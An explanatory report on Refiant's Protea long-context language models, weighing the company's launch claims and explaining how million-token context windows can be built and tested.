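# Protea: the long-context AI models launched by South Africa's Refiant in July 2026

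## What Refiant launched

Protea is a set of large language models, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots. The start-up Refiant launched it on 8 July 2026 in three versions, which accept up to 1 million, 5 million and 10 million tokens of text at once. A token is a short piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Refiant made all three versions available for free on its website, refiant.ai, with no waitlist or approval process. The Green Sheet's *Refiant releases Protea, a suite of long-context AI models* (2026) reprints the company's press release about the launch in full.

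A model that accepts this much text would let a user submit a whole archive, such as a company's regulatory filings or the code of a large program, and ask questions about all of it. With a smaller limit, someone has to split the archive or choose which parts to include.

### Tokens, parameters and the context window

A language model takes text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Software builds the answer one token at a time by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and running the model again. The developer fixes the list of possible tokens before training. Common words usually have their own token, while rare words and names break into several.

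Parameters are the numbers inside the model that turn a text into those probabilities. Training adjusts them on a very large amount of text until the model predicts well, and they normally stay fixed afterward. Large models have billions of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which Refiant compressed to run on a laptop before starting work on Protea, has about 120 billion.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It has to hold the user's question, any accompanying documents, the earlier conversation and usually the answer as the model writes it. Text in the window does not change the model's parameters, and the model cannot access it once it has dropped out. Google's *What is a long context window?* illustrates the difference between knowledge from training and knowledge from context with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and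 a single grammar manual. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could not translate into Kalamang from its training alone, but with the manual and some sample sentences in its context window, it translated from English about as well as a person who had learned from the same material.

Context windows have grown quickly. According to McKinsey's *What is a context window*, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could process 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Protea's largest version accepts nearly 5,000 times as many tokens.

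### How much text that is

Refiant equated 10 million tokens with about 7.5 million words, or 15,000 pages. That works out to the conventional ratios of 0.75 words per token and 500 words per full single-spaced page. McKinsey's estimate that a 2-million-token window holds a little over 3,000 pages implies nearly the same number of tokens per page.

The company also said the largest window holds up to five years of one person's email or Slack messages. At 7.5 million words, that is about 4,100 words a day, or some 5,800 per working day. This is plausible for someone with a busy inbox, but a real mailbox could fill the window much sooner, because stored email threads repeat earlier messages in every reply, and signatures and links take up tokens too. Refiant also compared the window to 20 to 30 years of a person's documents or reports, which works out to 500 to 750 pages a year.

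| Protea version | English words | Pages of 500 words | Email at 4,100 words a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 750,000 | 1,500 | 6 months |
| 5 million tokens | 3.75 million | 7,500 | 2½ years |
| 10 million tokens | 7.5 million | 15,000 | 5 years |

Program code divides into tokens differently from the English prose discussed above, and Refiant says Protea can read whole codebases. Magic, an AI company that announced a model with a very long window in 2024, estimated about ten tokens per line of code (quoted in Willison, 2024). At that rate, Protea's largest window holds around a million lines, and a larger codebase would have to be entered in parts.

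### The company

Viroshan Naicker, Siddharth Gutta and Mathew Haswell founded Refiant in 2025. Naicker, the chief executive, is a mathematician. According to Quenum (2026), in *Refiant CEO Viroshan Naicker Tackles AI Energy Costs with Model Optimization*, he is a South African entrepreneur who lectured at Rhodes University from 2011 to 2017, received a doctorate from the University of Johannesburg in 2015, and was a product director at Aphelian, a solar-focused insurance platform, in 2024 and 2025. Haswell, the chief operating and product officer, has a background in scaling up technology companies. Gutta is chief technology officer. In the press release, Refiant described the team's experience as spanning quantum mathematics, traditional finance and commercial scaling, so the finance background is presumably Gutta's. The three had worked together on earlier ventures, according to *Why we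 invested in Refiant AI* by VoLo Earth Ventures, the company's lead investor.

VoLo Earth, an American venture capital firm that backs climate technology, led the $5 million seed round (a start-up's first substantial funding) that Refiant announced on 9 April 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Refiant raises $5M to refine AI models with ‘nature-inspired’ energy efficiency* (2026) reported. At the time, Refiant was selling model compression, meaning methods that reduce the memory or computation a trained model needs. It argued that smaller models use less electricity, which helps explain a climate investor's interest. Refiant says its methods are inspired by nature, drawing on evolutionary search, which varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones, and on the way swarms coordinate.

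Long inputs were a secondary theme in Refiant's April funding announcement, which appears in Ethical Marketing News' *AI Startup Refiant Raises $5M to Slash Energy Footprint of Artificial Intelligence*. The announcement ended with the team's next goals, which included longer context windows, further compression and "model traceability". Protea followed three months later. It was the company's first major product launch after the funding, according to TechCabal's *South Africa-founded startup launches AI model with 10 million-token memory*.

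Refiant also cites research partnerships with Imperial College London and "UCL's Sargent Centre for Process Systems Engineering". The Sargent Centre, which has existed since 1989, actually belongs to both Imperial and University College London, according to Imperial College London's *About Sargent Centre*. The release may therefore describe two partnerships or a single one with the shared centre. It gives no subject for the research and no publication from it, so the partnerships provide little evidence in support of Protea. Refiant attributes them to its earlier compression work.

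Sources differ on whether Refiant is a South African company. The press release has a California dateline, and TechRound's *Refiant Raises $5M To Make AI 80% More Energy-Efficient* calls the firm a California start-up. Gibson (2026), in *SA’s Refiant debuts long-context AI models* for the South African outlet IT-Online, calls it a "South African start-up", while TechCabal, which covers African technology, calls it "South Africa-founded". ImpactAlpha's *VoLo Earth Ventures backs Refiant AI to curb AI energy usage* describes it as "US and South Africa-based", which probably reconciles these accounts. The South African label fits the company's origin and its chief executive's career, but Refiant also operates in the United States and raised its money there, which fits the California dateline.

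### What Refiant claimed

The press release is promotional writing, but it contains four claims that someone could test.

Refiant called the 10-million-token window "one of the largest ever made publicly available". Part of this claim is easy to check by submitting an input of that length and seeing whether the service accepts it. A careful tester would also confirm that the entire input reaches the model, because software can shorten an over-long text without notice.

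Refiant also called Protea "the first product of its kind to ship to production at this scale" and said competitors had so far only promised this. That is slightly at odds with the claim that Protea's context window is one of the largest ever made public, which implies that earlier public windows may have been as large or larger. Protea could still be first, but only if those earlier windows don't count as products "of its kind" or as being in "production". Refiant defined neither term, so the claim is hard to judge.

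Refiant's boldest claim is that Protea can process entire archives in a single pass "with full fidelity". The company also says Protea "successfully tackles" what researchers call the "lost in the middle" problem, in which models tend to use material at the start and end of a long input better than material in between. "Full fidelity" could mean that the model receives the complete original text rather than a summary or selection, or that it uses every part of the text equally well. A system might easily do the first without the second, and a customer who loads ten years of clinical trial data cares about the second. Refiant's mention of the "lost in the middle" problem suggests that it intended this stronger sense. If so, the claim should be tested at the full 10 million tokens, with the relevant material placed at many different positions.

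Refiant's last claim is that the window opens up uses that were "previously impossible" for businesses. It says engineering teams could take in an entire codebase and do a month's analysis in a day, and insurers could process years of claims in one pass. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, could work without losing track of their earlier reasoning. TechCabal's report adds legal teams that review hundreds of contracts together. The contracts would fit, since 500 of them at 15,000 words each would just fill the largest window. But Refiant named no customer who had done any of these things, and mostly described what teams "could" do. Companies already do this kind of work by searching an archive and giving a model the relevant passages, so "impossible" is a strong word. A useful test would compare Protea with that method on the same archive and the same questions.

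All four rest on the premise that the most capable rival models "struggle" beyond a few hundred thousand tokens. This makes more sense as a claim about how well models work at such lengths than about how much text they accept, because in July 2026 Google's Gemini already took up to a million tokens on its higher-priced plans, as TechCabal noted. Read that way, the claim applies to Protea as much as to any other model until results show otherwise.

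The press coverage does not independently confirm Refiant's claims. Gibson's article follows the press release almost word for word. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) presents Refiant as first in its headline, although the article attributes the claim about size to the company. Neither these reports nor TechCabal's describes a test of the models by the reporter or by anyone outside Refiant. Several outlets repeated the claims within two days, all from one source.

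### What the release leaves out

Refiant's release does not give Protea's base model, parameter count, architecture or test scores. It also does not mention a model card (a document in which a developer usually describes how it trained and tested a model, and where the model falls short), technical documentation or terms of use. The launch reports do not provide any of this information either.

The base model is probably the most important omission. Few small companies train a large language model from scratch, and doing so would be very hard with $5 million in seed funding. Refiant's earlier work altered a model that OpenAI had released, and Quenum described its business in April as improving existing models. It is therefore a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that Protea adapts somebody else's model to longer inputs. If Refiant named the original model, anyone could compare the two on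 the same short tasks to see whether the longer window had reduced accuracy.

The parameter count would indicate how much memory the model needs and roughly what it costs to run. The architecture, or the arrangement of computations inside the model, would show how it handles 10 million tokens and whether the three versions are separate models or one model with three limits. Publishing scores with a launch of this kind is not unusual. In December 2026, the American company Subquadratic released a model with a 4-million-token window and reported that it scored 92.6% at that full length on RULER, a set of tests for long inputs (*Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*, 2026).

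The terms of use matter because the suggested inputs are a person's mailbox, an insurer's claims files and clinical trial records. Anyone thinking of uploading such material would need to know how long Refiant keeps it and who can read it. The release also gives no end date for free access and no later price, so a business planning to build on Protea would have to ask about both.

Haswell might answer some of this by pointing out that anyone can try the models. He said that customers want models they can "test, break and build with", and Refiant invited teams to stress-test the window in their own industries. Open access counts in the company's favour, since a false claim about a public product is easier to expose than one about a private demonstration. But a fair test at 10 million tokens requires an archive of 15,000 pages, a set of questions with known answers, and enough repetitions to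 tell a pattern from luck. Refiant is better placed to do this than any visitor to its website, and had presumably run some kind of test before the launch.

### The prototype and the roadmap

Refiant said in the same release that it had a working internal prototype with a window of 100 million tokens. By the company's own conversion, that is 75 million words, or 150,000 pages. Magic, whose 2024 model had a window of the same length, compared it to about 750 novels. Refiant added that it was still exploring how best to benchmark the prototype and turn it into a product. The statement implies that some version of the software has run on an input of that length, but until Refiant decides how to measure the prototype, it cannot say much about how well it performs.

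Protea was to be the first phase of a three-stage roadmap, with further announcements over the following three months. Refiant did not say what the other two stages would contain. TechCabal understood them as product releases, which is a natural reading but goes slightly beyond the company's wording. Refiant did not link the 100-million-token prototype to either stage in the release.

The three months ended on 8 October 2026. As of early December, there were no known reports of a second or third stage. The most recent dated article on Protea was still *South Africa-Founded Refiant AI Debuts Protea, a Family of LLMs* (Whitehead, 2026), published on 10 July, two days after the launch. Small companies often miss their own deadlines, and Refiant may have announced something that no outlet covered, so the lack of reports is weak evidence about the state of the project.

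## Why millions of tokens are hard to process, and how it can be done

A context window as long as Protea's is hard to build because of attention, the operation a model uses to weigh earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Its computation grows with the square of the input's length, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as much computation. Its memory use grows only in proportion to the length, but still reaches hundreds of gigabytes at 10 million tokens. Researchers have found several ways to reduce these demands, but each has a drawback. Protea could use any of them, or a combination.

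### How attention works

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one token's vector to another's. In the sentence "The insurer rejected the claim because it arrived late", the vector for "it" is of little use until attention adds information from the vector for "claim".

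The layer multiplies each token's vector by three tables of parameters to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information the token needs, the key encodes what information it can supply, and the value is the information itself.

The layer then compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, including its own. Each comparison is a dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A large dot product indicates a good match. The layer divides it by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, to keep the scores in a moderate range. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*,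 a Google paper on long inputs, write the whole operation for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) vⱼ ÷ Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)

where both sums run from the first token to token i. If there are only three tokens and their scores are 2, 1 and 0, the weights come out at about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Long texts are hard to process because the number of comparisons grows with roughly the square of their length. The first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and the nth needs n, so a text of n tokens needs n(n+1)/2, or about n²/2. That is 5×10¹¹ comparisons at 1 million tokens and 5×10¹³ at 10 million. A layer also runs many copies of the operation in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries. At 10 million tokens, each head in every layer that attends to the full text must make 50 trillion comparisons.

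### Reading the input and writing the answer

*AttentionIndex* (2026) describes how a model handles a request in two stages. The model reads the whole input during prefill, then writes the answer one token at a time during decoding. The quadratic work happens in prefill, which the user experiences as the wait before the first word appears. Decoding takes less work because the model compares each new token only once with each token before it. Even so, each new token takes ten times as much attention work with a 10-million-token input as with a 1-million-token input.

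The published design of GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Refiant compressed before it built Protea, makes it possible to put numbers on this. It is only an example, and Protea is not necessarily based on it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers. Half of them attend to the full text, and the other half attend only to the latest 128 tokens. Each layer has 64 query heads, whose vectors have 64 entries.

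The 18 full-attention layers therefore contain 1,152 heads, which would make about 5.8×10¹⁶ comparisons on an input of 10 million tokens. Each comparison takes 256 additions and multiplications, half for the score and half for the weighted value, so the total is about 1.5×10¹⁹ operations. The rest of the model would add only about 10¹⁷ operations, because GPT-OSS-120B uses 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter. Attention would thus take about 140 times as much computation. A single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with a peak speed of around 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need at least four hours to process the input.

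By the same arithmetic, attention takes up about 93% of the work at 1 million tokens. That agrees well with a measurement in *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which found that attention could take over 90% of the processing time at that length in models built by the Chinese company Alibaba.

Prefill also uses memory for temporary values. At 1 million tokens, one part of a single layer in Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model needed 71 GB for these values. Yang and colleagues reduced this by 96.7% by processing the text in pieces of 32,768 tokens. This does not reduce the number of comparisons, because each piece still attends to everything before it.

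### The KV cache

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it, so they do not change as the text grows. Software can therefore compute them once and save them in a store called the KV cache for use with later tokens. Without it, the model would have to process the whole archive again for every word it wrote.

The size of the cache follows from the design of the model. For each token, it holds one key and one value for every key-value head in every layer:

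bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × entries per vector × bytes per number

In GPT-OSS-120B, groups of eight query heads share one key-value head, so each layer has 8 key-value heads instead of 64. Only the 18 full-attention layers have a cache that grows with the input. The other layers keep just 128 tokens, and *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) notes that their part of the cache stays the same size regardless of the text's length. At the usual two bytes per number, the formula gives 2 × 18 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 36,864 bytes, or about 37 KB per token. A token of English text takes four or five bytes in a file, so the cache is roughly 8,000 times as large as the text itself.

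| Input length | Comparisons per head, per layer | KV cache of GPT-OSS-120B | 80 GB chips needed for the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 5×10¹¹ | 37 GB | 1 |
| 5 million tokens | 1.25×10¹³ | 184 GB | 3 |
| 10 million tokens | 5×10¹³ | 369 GB | 5 |

OpenAI designed the model's parameters to fit on one chip with 80 GB of memory, and they take up about 65 GB. At 10 million tokens, the cache would take up 369 GB, more than five times as much as the model. A service would need six such chips to hold both. The cache would cover only one user's archive, so a second user with a different archive would need another 369 GB.

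This is modest compared with other designs. In the 2024 announcement that Willison quoted, Magic calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would need 638 H100 chips to store the cache for 100 million tokens. The cache grows in proportion to the text, so 10 million tokens would need about 64 chips. GPT-OSS-120B needs far less because it shares its key-value heads and limits half its layers to a short window. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching* estimated the effect of both choices for a hypothetical model with the same layout and 5 trillion parameters. As the context grew from 32,000 to 5 million tokens, attention added 0.39 milliseconds to each decoding step. It added 0.77 milliseconds without the short windows, and 3.1 milliseconds with eight times as many key-value heads.

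*Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026), which describes an attempt to speed up this same model, warns that limiting every layer to a short window usually harms quality seriously, because some layers depend on distant text. Its method converts only the layers that can best tolerate a short window.

Compressing a model's parameters does not shrink the cache. Refiant ran its compressed GPT-OSS-120B on a laptop with 12 GB of memory, according to SiliconANGLE. Even if the parameters took up no room, 12 GB would hold the cache for only about 325,000 tokens. Refiant must have needed something beyond its earlier kind of compression to reach 10 million tokens.

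### Stretching the position encoding

Word order is another obstacle. The attention formula doesn't account for it, so developers have to supply it separately. Most models do this by rotating each query and key through an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the score for a pair reflects how far apart the two tokens are. A model trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens has no training on distances of 500,000 tokens, and its accuracy drops when it has to handle them.

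One remedy is to adjust the token positions so that they resemble those used in training. OpenAI used one such method, YaRN, to extend GPT-OSS-120B's context to 131,072 tokens. Ten million tokens is about 76 times that length.

Qwen2.5-1M, the family of models that Yang and colleagues describe, combines this approach with extra training. The team trained the models on progressively longer texts, from 4,096 tokens up to 262,144. A model can usually predict the next word of an ordinary document from the last few paragraphs, so they added artificial tasks that depend on distant text, such as putting shuffled paragraphs back in order. They then extended the models' limit from 262,144 tokens to 1 million with two changes that required no further training.

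The main change, Dual Chunk Attention, divides the input into chunks. Two tokens in the same chunk keep their true distance. For tokens in different chunks, the software substitutes a smaller distance that occurred in training. A separate rule for neighbouring chunks ensures that words on either side of a boundary still count as close together.

The other change comes from YaRN and sharpens the softmax. It is needed because the weights must add up to 1 however long the text is. Suppose one token is relevant and all the others score zero. To receive half of the total weight, the relevant token needs a score of about 7 among a thousand tokens, but about 14 among a million and 16 among 10 million. YaRN compensates by dividing every score by a number t, given by

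√(1/t) = 0.1 × ln(s) + 1

where s is the ratio of the input's length to the training length. At four times the training length, this multiplies the scores by about 1.3. Going from 262,144 tokens to 10 million would multiply them by about 1.9.

Stretching works surprisingly well on easy tasks. With Dual Chunk Attention, ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained on at most 32,000 tokens, found a number hidden in up to 1 million tokens of filler more than 80% of the time. That is about 30 times their training length, not far from the stretch a model like Qwen2.5-1M would need to reach 10 million. But performance on harder tasks drops at much shorter lengths. On RULER, the set of long-input tests that Subquadratic also used, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.4 at 128,000 tokens without the two changes and 55.1 with them. The version trained on longer texts scored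 84.4. Even at only four times the original length, stretching gave less than half the improvement that training on longer texts did.

Because the software reuses the same small distances for many far-off chunks, the model also has less information about which of two distant passages came first. This could matter for a mailbox or a claims file, although dates in the text would help.

Above all, stretching saves no computation. With full attention, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-1M model took 12.2 minutes to read 1 million tokens on eight of Nvidia's H20 chips. At 10 million tokens, the same setup would take 18 to 20 hours, if it had enough memory. A developer could make a model accept 10 million tokens by stretching alone, but could hardly offer that model to the public for free.

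### Sparse attention

Softmax gives most tokens in a long text almost no weight, so sparse attention compares each query with only a small selection of earlier tokens.

To speed up Qwen2.5-1M, Yang and colleagues built on MInference, which uses a regular pattern in attention weights. Some tokens matter to nearly every later token, and others matter because they lie a certain distance back. MInference sets in advance how many tokens of each type an attention head can use, then selects the tokens as the text comes in. Together with improvements to the surrounding software, this cut the wait at 1 million tokens from 12.2 minutes to 109 seconds.

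Their first attempt set limits as MInference does, by testing on short texts, typically of less than 32,000 tokens, because full attention on longer ones takes too much memory. With those limits, the 7-billion-parameter model found a planted sentence only 60% of the time or less in some tests beyond 400,000 tokens. With full attention, the same model found most of the sentences even at 1 million. The team then measured the selected tokens' share of the full softmax total on million-token texts and raised the limits wherever that share was too low. This restored most of the accuracy and kept prefill about four times as fast as with full attention. A selection rule that works at one length can thus fail without warning at another, which is a good reason to test Protea at its full length.

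Newer models use a small trained component, an indexer, to choose the tokens. *LiteTopK* (2026) gives the formula for the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed. For each query token t and earlier token s, the indexer computes

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ·kₛ)

where the sum runs over a few lightweight heads, and w is the weight given to each. The model then performs ordinary attention on the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. As *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) points out, this skips about 98.4% of a 128,000-token text with almost no loss of quality. In a text of 10 million tokens, 2,048 is only one token in about 4,900.

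However, the indexer still has to score every earlier token for every query. Each comparison takes little compute, but there are as many of them as in full attention. In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) measured prefill time in GLM-5.3-Flash, a recent model with an indexer. At 10 million tokens, choosing the tokens took 98% of a sparse layer's time. If the choice had taken no time, the layer would have been 58 times as fast.

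Their solution is to group similar keys into clusters and compare each query with the average of a cluster. Arranging the clusters in a tree, from larger to smaller, reduces the comparisons further. The search starts with the largest clusters, keeps the most promising and continues only inside those. The number of comparisons per query then grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so it rises only slightly between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The method also compares each query directly with the first and most recent tokens.

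At 10 million tokens, the method made prefill in one attention layer 22.7 times as fast as GLM-5.3-Flash's own sparse attention. In a layer of Qwen-3.8-27B, which uses full attention, it made prefill 72.4 times as fast and decoding 42.5 times as fast. Accuracy stayed similar across various tasks. These speedups are for single layers, so a whole model would gain less. Still, these results are the most direct evidence that a 10-million-token window is technically feasible with a capable model.

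A small company could also use this method. Kubicek and colleagues left the original model's parameters unchanged and trained only two small tables per layer to imitate its attention, which costs far less than training a new model. Their paper came out in October 2026, three months after Protea, so Refiant could not have copied the method from it. But clustering keys was not a new idea, and HSA-UltraLong, an earlier sparse method in their comparison, had already been tested for accuracy at 16 million tokens. Most of the other methods they list had not been tested beyond 1 million.

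Sparse attention can miss a relevant passage. If the indexer leaves out a token, the rest of that layer cannot use it, although another layer might still select it. Methods that score blocks of neighbouring tokens by a summary can miss a single important word, because it may barely affect the summary of its block. Questions about the whole text are also difficult, because each attention query covers so little of it at once.

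Most of these methods save time but still keep the full 369 GB KV cache, because any token might be needed later. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a released model with a 1-million-token window that reduces both computation and cache size. Some of its layers merge neighbouring cache entries and then select among the merged entries. Others merge many more entries at a time and attend to all of the results. At 1 million tokens, the larger version needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. However, a merged entry may blur the details of the original tokens.

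### A memory of fixed size

A more radical approach replaces the growing cache with a memory that stays the same size however long the text is. In the simplest version, the memory is a table of numbers, M. For each new token, the model fades the old contents a little and adds the product of the token's value and key:

Mₜ = Aₜ Mₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Here A controls the fading. To look something up, the model multiplies the table by a query. Processing the ten-millionth token takes no more computation than processing the tenth, so the total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. State-space models such as Mamba belong to this group.

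The drawback is limited capacity. If each key has 64 entries, at most 64 keys can be independent, and a plain table can return exact values for only that many. Storing more interferes with the values already there. A large model has many such tables, but 10 million tokens would still exceed their capacity unless the model discarded most of the detail.

ATLAS, the design by Behrouz and colleagues, raises the memory's capacity by using a small neural network in place of a table. It also expands each key by multiplying its entries together, which makes room for more independent keys. Its rule for writing to the memory is better too, because it fits the memory to a stretch of recent tokens together and can so store a passage as a whole, whereas most earlier designs fit only the latest token. These adjustments happen while the model reads and leave everything outside the memory as it was after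 training.

On BABILong, a test with questions about facts scattered through long stretches of unrelated text, ATLAS achieved over 80% accuracy at 10 million tokens, the length Refiant advertises. Titans, an earlier Google design, performed about as well up to 1 million tokens but dropped off at 10 million. ATLAS's result is impressive, but the researchers had first trained the model further on this type of task, as the benchmark's rules allow. The model could learn from that training which kind of sentence to remember, whereas someone who uploads a mailbox hasn't told the model what they will ask.

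ATLAS's results on exact recall are less encouraging. In one RULER test, the model has to retrieve a single planted item from the surrounding text. ATLAS scored 100% at 4,000 tokens, 93% at 8,000 and 84% at 16,000, which is less than 0.2% of Protea's largest window. DeltaNet, an older design with a fixed-size memory, scored 5.4% at 16,000. A hybrid that combines ATLAS with ordinary attention over recent tokens scored 97%, recovering much of the loss at these lengths.

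All these models were small by current standards, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the team trained them on windows of 4,000 tokens. A larger memory in a larger model would hold more, but a model with a fixed-size memory would still have to select what to keep before it processes the question, unless the user puts the question first. Models with full or sparse attention can look up the stored keys and values after the question arrives.

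Magic may have used something of this type. It said its model needed only a small fraction of one H100's memory for 100 million tokens, which would be hard to achieve with any standard full cache. Refiant has given no comparable figure for Protea.

### Retrieval inside the service

A service can also accept 10 million tokens without the model processing them all. Software splits the upload into passages, scores each one against the user's question, and gives the best matches to a model with an ordinary context window. If the provider runs this software behind its website, the user sees only a box that accepts very long text.

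If the software passes on 100,000 of 10 million tokens, the model reads 1% of the text and makes one ten-thousandth of the comparisons. The KV cache for GPT-OSS-120B would shrink from 369 GB to under 4 GB.

Alibaba's Qwen-Agent, for example, combines retrieval with reading the document chunk by chunk and reasoning in steps. Alibaba's 2024 write-up, which Yang and colleagues cite, presented it as a way to take a model from 8,000 tokens to 1 million. The team later used Qwen-Agent to answer questions about long documents and trained Qwen2.5-1M on the answers. They must have considered those answers good enough to train on, which suggests that retrieval is a serious competitor to a long context window.

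Its weakness is that the software must select the relevant passages before the model has read them. This is easy if the question and the passage use the same words, but much harder if the answer depends on two documents that only make sense together, or if the user asks what is missing from an archive. Reading every chunk in turn avoids some of these failures but takes much longer, and the model has to use notes to carry its findings from one chunk to the next.

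Refiant's claim of a single pass, which IT-Online also printed, counts against this explanation. Taken literally, the claim rules out retrieval. Sparse attention is harder to exclude, because a model that uses it still processes every token, even though each query attends to only a few, and a marketing writer could fairly call that a single pass.

### Storing the cache in fewer bits

Quantization, which means storing the numbers in the cache less precisely, works with any attention method that keeps a cache. The calculation for GPT-OSS-120B assumed 16 bits per number. Rounding to fewer bits saves memory and speeds up decoding, because the chip has less data to fetch for each new token.

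Crude rounding can damage attention, since a few entries in a vector are often far larger than the others. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) first applies a random rotation to each vector. This spreads the large values across the whole vector, so that every entry follows nearly the same known distribution. The software can then round all the entries with a table prepared in advance, without analysing the data. One version also uses an extra bit per entry to correct the remaining error, so that the dot products between queries and keys are correct on average.

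Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.06 on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, with both 16 and 3.5 bits per number. With 2.5 bits, it scored 49.44. In the example of GPT-OSS-120B at 10 million tokens, 3.5 bits would reduce the cache from 369 GB, which needs five chips, to about 81 GB, which almost fits on one. With 2.5 bits, the cache would take up about 58 GB.

The quality might not hold up at this length. Zandieh and colleagues tested the recall of a planted sentence only up to 104,000 tokens, about 1% of Protea's largest window. Every rounding error slightly changes a score, and 10 million tokens include about a hundred times as many irrelevant tokens as in that test that could gain weight by mistake. GPT-OSS-120B also has shorter key vectors than the model they tested, with 64 entries instead of 128. Under their formula, this doubles the limit on the squared error for vectors of the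 same magnitude. Each additional bit divides that limit by four, so a developer could recover the accuracy with a somewhat larger cache.

Quantization leaves the number of comparisons unchanged, so it cannot make a 10-million-token window practical by itself. Developers therefore combine it with other methods. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that stores its main cache in 4 bits, shares parts of it between layers and reads it with sparse attention.

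### How a user could tell the methods apart

Users cannot see inside Protea, but these methods should produce different results in tests. The easiest test is to send inputs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 million tokens and measure how quickly the time to the first token grows. A tester could also hide many random codes in the text, each with its own label, and ask for one of them at the end. A third test is to ask for something that depends on the entire input, such as the most frequent word, which is also one of the tasks in RULER.

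| Method | Wait at 8 million tokens, compared with 1 million | One of many random codes | Most frequent word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention with stretched positions | About 60 times as long | Should succeed if the stretching holds up | Possible |
| Sparse attention, indexer scores every token | Between 8 and 64 times | Should usually succeed | Difficult |
| Sparse attention with a tree of clusters | About 9 times | Should usually succeed | Difficult |
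| Fixed-size memory | About 8 times | Gets worse as codes are added | Possible if the model keeps a tally |
| Built-in retrieval | Much less than 8 times once the text is indexed | Easy if the question repeats the label | Fails unless the software reads every chunk |

The timings are comparable only if the service uses the same number of chips for each input. It might well assign more chips to longer inputs, which would make full attention appear to need less computation than it does. Some services also begin processing a file as soon as the user uploads it, so the tester should start the clock at the upload. Each test should use new text, because the service may have kept the cache from an earlier request. Repeating the measurement at different times of day would help separate the model's processing time from time spent in a queue.

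Random codes test recall better than real facts do, because a model cannot produce them from its training or by guessing. The number of codes matters more than their length. A fixed-size memory might preserve one strange string because it stands out, but would have trouble holding several thousand. To detect retrieval, the tester should avoid repeating the text's label for a code in the question. If the text says that a code belongs to "the harbour master's youngest daughter", the question could ask for the code of a girl whose father supervises ships. A search for similar words might miss the passage, although a good modern search system, which compares meanings, might still find it.

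A question about the whole input is informative only if the model answers it correctly. A wrong answer could come from retrieval or sparse attention, but models that attend to everything also miscount. A right answer could come from a short program that the service wrote to count the words, so the tester could instead ask for something no simple program can work out, such as how many of 2,000 invented letters express regret without using the word "sorry". If Protea answered that correctly and its response time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text, it would probably not be using ordinary retrieval or full attention. It could still be reading the archive in chunks, so the result would not prove that the model had read it in a single pass.

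## Refiant's compression method and its measurements

Refiant has published more about its earlier compression work than about Protea. Its figures come from a laptop demonstration and a test organised by its lead investor. Several of these figures conflict, and simple arithmetic helps show which are plausible.

### How Refiant describes its method

According to the Protea press release in The Green Sheet, Refiant uses "evolutionary search and swarm-style optimisation", two general techniques for problems with too many possible solutions to check one by one. The company's April announcement also mentions a focus on "model weights and retraining" (weights are a model's parameters). TechCabal's *South Africa-founded Refiant AI raises $5 million to build leaner AI models* reports that Refiant reduces a model's computational weight and then retrains it to maintain performance.

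The lead investor, VoLo Earth Ventures, instead describes a new architecture that "routes computation selectively" to the most relevant information, much as each bird in a flock responds only to the signals closest to it. This sounds more like sparse attention than compression. It could also describe GPT-OSS-120B before Refiant changed it. According to OpenAI, each layer of that model has 128 blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks four for each token, so only a small share of the parameters is active at a time.

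Refiant has not disclosed what its search varies, how it scores candidates or how much it retrains the model afterward. The published examples below show what these techniques can do with language models, but Refiant's version may work differently.

### Evolutionary search

A typical use in compression is to decide how many bits to assign to each part of a model, because rounding damages some parts much more than others. *dMX* (2026) notes that researchers often need a mixture of precisions to get below four bits per parameter without losing too much quality.

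*Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models* (Anand, 2026) gives a toy example with six equally sized tables of weights. Giving each table 4 bits per weight takes 24 units of space. Giving them 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 8 bits per weight takes the same space, and works better if the last table is sensitive to rounding and the first two are not.

An evolutionary search starts with several such lists and scores each one by running the model with it. It keeps the better lists and makes new ones from them, either by changing an entry at random (mutation) or by joining parts of two lists (crossover). Crossover might produce 8, 8, 4, 4, 4, 8, which totals 36 units. A repair step then lowers entries at random until the list fits the budget. The cycle repeats until the scores stop improving or time runs out.

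Checking every list is impossible for a real model. *SFMP* (2026) counts 224 layers of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, so even choosing between two bit widths for each layer gives 2²²⁴ allocations, or about 3×10⁶⁷.

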